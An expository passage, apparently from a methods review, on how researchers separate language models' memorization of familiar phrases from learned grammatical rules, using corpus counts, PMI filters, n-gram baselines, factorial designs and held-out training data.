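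## What other tests found when they separated familiar from novel items

Thoma and Roth's models responded far more to the familiarity of the probe items than to the repetition pattern. Other tests that separated familiar from novel items had mixed results. In some, models did as well on items with a count of zero as on frequent ones, while in others, corpus frequency predicted most of the models' behavior.

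### Adjective-noun pairs with a count of zero

In 2024, Ross and colleagues tested whether models can interpret adjective-noun pairs that were absent from their training data. They asked questions such as "Is a fake watch still a watch?" about 798 pairs. Of these, 180 never occur in C4, a web corpus they used as a proxy for the undisclosed training data of Llama, Mixtral and Qwen models.

One test put 28 of the pairs into short stories that determined the answer. For example, a fake crowd is arguably still a crowd if it's made of paid actors, but not if it's made of painted dummies. All but one model did about as well on pairs absent from C4 as on frequent pairs. The exception, Llama 2 70B Chat, answered "Unsure" more often for the absent pairs, and those answers counted as errors.

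This result is weaker than it seems because only 6 of the 28 pairs were absent from C4, which gives 12 questions at two stories per pair. At 80% accuracy, the standard error would be about 12 points if the questions were independent, so the test could easily miss a 15-point advantage for frequent pairs.

A larger test without stories used all 798 pairs and compared the models' ratings with people's. For the best model, Llama 3 70B Instruct, a regression found no effect of pair frequency on how closely the ratings agreed. This is better evidence because the test included 180 absent pairs. But a model could do equally well on present and absent pairs by using only the adjective. A baseline that answered "Unsure" for every adjective like "fake" and "Definitely yes" for every ordinary adjective beat all the models except Llama 3 70B Instruct on a looser measure of agreement.

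C4 is also a small proxy, with about 200 billion tokens compared with the roughly 15 trillion Meta used to train Llama 3. If both were the same kind of text, then by the rule of three, a pair with a count of zero in C4 could still occur more than 200 times in Llama 3's training data. Many of the 180 pairs may be new to the model, but a zero count in C4 can't establish that for any one of them.

A model may judge a new adjective-noun pair by analogy instead of combining the meanings of its words. For example, it could infer that a counterfeit scarf is a scarf because a counterfeit purse is a purse. In *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?*, Ross, Davidson and Kim (2025) built a program that uses this method. It stores people's ratings of the frequent pairs and predicts the ratings of any other pair from up to five similar ones.

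Ross and colleagues measured the distance between predicted and human ratings on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). On the absent pairs, the program's distance was 0.25 at best, compared with 0.17 for Llama 3 70B Instruct. The two also failed on different pairs, since the program's errors explained only 12% of the variance in the model's. They conclude that the model isn't relying on analogy alone. But their program had only 279 stored pairs, and a language model is trained on vastly more text, so the model could still be relying on analogy alone with a much larger memory.

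### Filtering out associated words

Testers can also use PMI to remove familiar associations from test sentences and see whether a model's preference disappears. In *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024) did this for gender. They scored each word by its PMI with "she" minus its PMI with "he", using counts from ten-word windows in the Pile. They kept a sentence only if every word scored from −0.65 to 0.65.

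They then gave 28 models pairs of sentences that differ only in the pronoun, such as "We appreciate that he's here" and "We appreciate that she's here". They called a model neutral on a pair if neither version was more than 1.65 times as probable as the other. The models were neutral on only 9% to 41% of the filtered pairs. Winobias and Winogender, in the table below, are older tests of stereotypes about occupations.

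| Test | Pairs before filtering | Pairs after filtering | Largest change in a model's neutral share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short generated sentences | 4,404 | 3,701 | 1.3 points |
| Winobias | 1,586 | 409 | 6.2 points |
| Winogender | 240 | 107 | 11.8 points |

Belem and colleagues conclude that the bias doesn't come only from gender-related words. That seems right, but the filter had some effect. On Winogender, the neutral share rose for 19 of the 21 models in their main table, and the median change was about 6 points. The 19 increases aren't independent evidence, because all the models answered the same 107 items, but gender-related words probably contributed a little to the bias.

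A PMI filter also doesn't remove the effect of one pronoun being more common than the other. In an invented example, "he" occurs 3 million times and "she" 1 million times, and "vacations" occurs near "he" 300 times and near "she" 100 times. PMI divides out the frequency of the pronouns, so "vacations" has the same PMI with both and passes the filter. But a model that simply reproduced the corpus would make "he" three times as probable and fail the test of neutrality.

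Pronoun frequency can't be the whole explanation either. On the short generated sentences, Mixtral 8x7B mostly favored "he", while MPT 30B mostly favored "she".

### How much n-gram frequency predicts

Michaelov and colleagues measured how word frequency influences models' predictions on ordinary text. They used sentences that do not occur in the models' training data. For each of 1,418 model checkpoints, they predicted the probability the model would give each word, based on the word's frequency, its probability given the previous four words in the corpus, and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words.

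Early in training, when the models relied mainly on word frequency, these predictors explained up to 98% of the variance. As training went on, the models relied more on 5-gram probability and less on word frequency. The share of variance the predictors explained fell, most in the largest models, but after the first 128 steps it never dropped below half.

Model size has a similar effect in Jacobs and Grobol (2026), *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*. They compared models' next-word predictions with 5-gram scores from Wikipedia on 3,085 unfinished sentences, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". The rank correlation fell from 0.57 for Pythia with 70 million parameters to 0.44 for Pythia with 2.8 billion.

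Jacobs and Grobol also compared Pythia models trained on the full Pile with those trained on the deduplicated version. The deduplicated models correlated less with the 5-gram scores, and the difference was largest for small models. This comparison is better evidence about the effect of repetition than a correlation within one model, because the training data itself changed.

A model that had learned grammar and meaning would also favor frequent continuations, so a high correlation doesn't mean that a model is looking up n-grams. Michaelov and colleagues also used sentences that were new to the models, which rules out recall of whole sentences. But n-gram frequency could account for a large part of almost any test score, and testers have to find out how much it accounts for on their own items.

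### Two studies of word order

People say "bread and butter" partly out of habit, but they also follow general tendencies, such as putting the shorter word first. Houghton, Sagae and Morgan (2025), in *The Role of Abstract Representations and Observed Preferences*, tested which of these influences language models. They used 594 such phrases to test eight models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Llama 3 with 70 billion.

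For each phrase, they predicted the model's preference for one order from the preference in Google's n-gram counts, the preference implied by the general tendencies, and the phrase's overall frequency. They also let the effect of each preference vary with frequency. The preference in the counts had a clear effect, and it was stronger for common phrases. The general tendencies had no clear effect, even for rare phrases like "alibis and excuses", where people rely on them heavily.

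But the models don't simply copy the counts. *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* covers six models and eight languages and reports that the models often favored the more common order but matched the strength of the preference less well.

Results for the second kind of word order suggest the opposite. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* examines why models prefer "two fluffy dogs" to "fluffy two dogs". The researchers edited 100 million tokens of Wikipedia so that every noun phrase they found with several modifiers kept only one. For example, "those two dogs" would become "those dogs" or "two dogs". Models trained on this text still preferred the normal order in 70% to 76% of 150 test pairs, although their training text didn't show how to order two modifiers.

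PMI with the noun did not explain the preference. It predicted the models' choices for only 52% to 54% of items, where chance is 50%, and the correlation between the PMI difference and the strength of the preference was slightly negative.

This rules out one statistic as the explanation, but not all of them. For instance, the training text has tens of thousands of numerals and adjectives after the noun, as in "step 5", but no demonstratives such as "those" in that position. The researchers note that this difference could contribute to the preference for "those two dogs", though it can't explain the whole pattern.

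The two findings are compatible. Houghton and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have learned the general tendencies but not use them for phrases it has already read. The models in the modifier study had not read the phrases they were tested on, so they could not rely on memory of them. The order of modifiers in English is also much stricter than the order of "bread" and "butter", so it is easier to learn. Word pairs with a count of zero in an open model's corpus would be a fairer test of the general tendencies, and Houghton and colleagues plan to try this with OLMo.

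### Crossing familiarity with the rule

In a factorial design, the tester varies familiarity and the rule separately and tests every combination. Thoma and Roth did this with primes and probes. For number words and plurals, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented averages of the noun's surprisal):

| | Plural noun | Singular noun | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plural phrase is seen | 5 bits | 12 bits | 7 bits |
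| The plural phrase is unseen | 11 bits | 16 bits | 5 bits |

The 5 bits in the second row are evidence that the model uses a rule, provided that familiar word pairs can't explain them. The extra 2 bits in the first row may come from memory of the particular phrases.

Even if the difference were 5 bits in both rows, the model might still have memorized a great deal, because exposure to "two proud parents" could raise the probability of "parent" as well as "parents". The subtraction would then cancel the effect. Hu and colleagues found that the log probabilities of the two sentences in a minimal pair are strongly correlated, though less so when the sentences differ more in meaning.

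*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) used a large factorial design. For each of the 67 kinds of minimal pair in BLiMP, a standard grammar test, White and Arase generated 1,000 new pairs from common words, 1,000 from rare words and 1,000 from very rare words. The common words occur roughly 3 to 300 times per million words, and the very rare ones 16 to 160 times per billion. One of the rare-word sentences is "This taxonomy alters these dealerships."

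When the rarest words replaced the most common ones, the average log probability per word of the grammatical sentences fell by 2.58. If the logarithms are natural, each word became about 13 times less probable on average. But the seven base models preferred the grammatical sentence almost as often, with accuracy falling by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points from starting values of 76% to 79%.

The average combines different results for different kinds of grammar. Scores on word forms and agreement, such as "these dealerships", held steady or rose slightly. The largest losses came where the answer depends on facts about one word. Rejecting "These enterprisers were lolled by the gasman", for example, depends on the fact that "loll" takes no object, which a model has had few chances to learn. These results are stronger evidence that a model has learned a general rule for agreement than that it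 has learned one for verbs and their objects.

White and Arase varied the frequency of words, not phrases, and took the frequencies from a general word list instead of the training data. Most of their sentences, even those made of common words, are so odd that they probably don't appear in any corpus. The experiment therefore compares familiar words with unfamiliar ones and doesn't measure memory of whole phrases.

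A factorial design can also separate grammar from knowledge of the world, as in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026). "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" implies that the tiny rock is easier to lift. A model could get this right from knowledge of the world, without understanding "let alone". The researchers therefore measured how much more surprising "harder" was than "easier" in the next sentence, and compared this with the same difference after "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, or a huge one". Only a larger difference after "let alone" counted as correct.

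Several of the 36 models passed, including some with fewer than 400 million parameters. Models trained on roughly as much text as a person encounters did not. Models with saved checkpoints learned where such phrases can occur well before they learned what the phrases mean. Different kinds of knowledge may therefore require different amounts of exposure.

Scivetti and colleagues also looked up their phrases with infini-gram and found "let alone" about 4,300 times per billion tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining data. They read 100 examples of each phrase from a corpus of American English. Every "let alone" had the intended meaning, but only 44 examples of "much less" and 31 of "never mind" did, so counting a string can greatly overstate how often the construction appears.

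### Using the count as a covariate

If the items don't divide neatly into groups, the tester can keep them all and include the count in a regression:

score = a + b·R + c·log(count + 1) + d·R·log(count + 1)

The score is the log probability of a string, and R is 1 if the string follows the rule and 0 if it breaks it. Adding 1 to the count allows for counts of zero. The coefficient b is the advantage of following the rule when the count is zero, so a clearly positive b supports a rule. The coefficient c is the effect of the count on strings that break the rule, and d shows whether the advantage of following the rule grows with the count.

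The regression should also include other properties of the items. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), a test of agreement in many languages, includes sentence length, the distance between subject and verb, and the number of tokens in each verb form. Models made more errors when the correct form had more tokens than the incorrect one.

The models also made more errors in sentences to which they assigned a low probability overall. But that probability comes from the same model as the test score, so it can't replace a corpus count.

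Some acceptability scores have a correction for word frequency built in. One of them, SLOR, served as a control in *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025):

SLOR = (log P(sentence) − sum of log P(word)) / number of words

The sentence's probability comes from a language model and the words' probabilities from their corpus frequencies. Apart from the division by length, this is the simple PMI formula with the model's probability in place of the corpus count. It has the same weakness, so a stock phrase such as "proud parents" would still raise a sentence's score.

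A model may have remembered test items even if the count coefficient is near zero. Errors in the counts pull the coefficient towards zero. This is another reason to be cautious about the missing frequency effect in Ross and colleagues' study, which took its counts from a proxy corpus. The regression also assumes that the score changes linearly with the logarithm of the count. If the first one or two copies had most of the effect and further copies added little, a straight line would fit badly and could miss the effect.

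### Running an n-gram model on the same items

An n-gram model predicts the next word from counts alone, so its score on a test shows how well a model can do without rules. Michaelov and colleagues used a simple version called Stupid Backoff. To score "parents" after "two proud", it divides the count of "two proud parents" by the count of "two proud", which gives 600/20,000, or 0.03. If the full phrase has a count of zero, it drops the first word, repeats the calculation and multiplies the result by a penalty, usually 0.4.

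"Happy plumbers" occurred 2,000 times in the earlier invented corpus, but "three happy plumbers" never occurred. Suppose "happy" occurs 100 million times, "happy plumber" 5,000 times and "three happy plumber" never.

| Ending | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| plumbers | 0.4 × 2,000 / 100,000,000 | 0.000008 |
| plumber | 0.4 × 5,000 / 100,000,000 | 0.00002 |

The n-gram model assigns a higher probability to the singular, but the plural is correct. If a language model assigns a higher probability to the plural in many items like this one, it must be using something besides these counts. The items that the n-gram model gets wrong are therefore the most informative part of a test.

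If "happy plumber" had occurred only 500 times, the n-gram model would have chosen the plural without using any rule, even though the full phrase never occurs in the corpus. On a test full of such items, it could score as well on unseen phrases as on seen ones. Equal scores from a language model on that test would therefore not be evidence against memorization, because memorizing parts of the phrases is enough to produce equal scores.

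N-gram counts from a corpus other than the model's own training data may be good enough for this purpose. When Michaelov and colleagues made this substitution, the explained variance hardly changed. That result was an average over tens of thousands of words, though, and a short list of unusual items could be more sensitive to the choice of corpus.

A language model that beats the n-gram model may still not have learned a rule. It could have learned "three happy builders" and treated "plumbers" as a similar word, which an n-gram model can't do. The analogy program of Ross and colleagues is a baseline for how well a model could do by this kind of analogy alone.

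### Training without the items

Withholding the test items from training removes most doubts about whether the model has read them. The modifier study and *Unpacking Let Alone* (Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) both used this approach. In the second study, models trained on a human-scale amount of text were sensitive to the form of "let alone" even when the researchers had filtered related constructions out of the training data, but the models did not learn its meaning.

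An artificial language gives even more control, because the tester can calculate what the rule alone predicts. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) used a language of 60 tokens in six categories of ten. Each string contains one token from each of five categories in a fixed order, with a token from the sixth at the beginning or the end. The researchers trained small models on half of the 2 million possible strings.

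A model that guessed every token at random would give each string a surprisal of 35.4 bits. A model that had learned only the rule would give every valid string a probability of 1 in 2 million, which is a surprisal of 20.9 bits. Because the rule doesn't favor any valid string over another, an average below 20.9 bits on the training strings indicates memorization.

Early in training, the surprisal of both training strings and withheld strings fell towards 20.9 bits. It stayed near that level in the smallest of the three models. In the two larger models, it later dropped below that level for training strings and rose above it for withheld strings. When withheld strings were compared with random training strings at the end of training, the training string was more probable in about 88% of comparisons for the middle model and nearly 100% for the largest (chance is 50%).

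Even complete memorization would barely change the average score on the training strings. If a model divided its probability equally among the million training strings, each would have a surprisal of 19.9 bits, only 1 bit less than the rule predicts. The surprisal of the withheld strings, however, can rise without limit, so a tester has to look at both groups to detect memorization here.

A test that records only right and wrong answers could miss memorization. Suppose a model's surprisal is 20 bits for training strings, 26 bits for withheld strings and 45 bits for strings that break the rule (invented numbers). The valid string always has the lower surprisal, so the model scores 100% on both groups, even though it clearly remembers its training strings. The equal scores support the conclusion that the model has also learned the rule, but they don't rule out memorization. A tester can check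 for that only by comparing the surprisals of training and withheld strings.

The late stage in this experiment may have little bearing on ordinary language models. Wang and colleagues trained for a million steps of 128 strings each, so the models went through the training data 128 times. Ordinary models train on most of their pretraining text far fewer times, though they may train on widely copied text as often. Training from scratch is also affordable mainly for small models, which may learn less from the same text than large ones. For a larger open model, a tester can instead repeat a short stretch of training on edited data.
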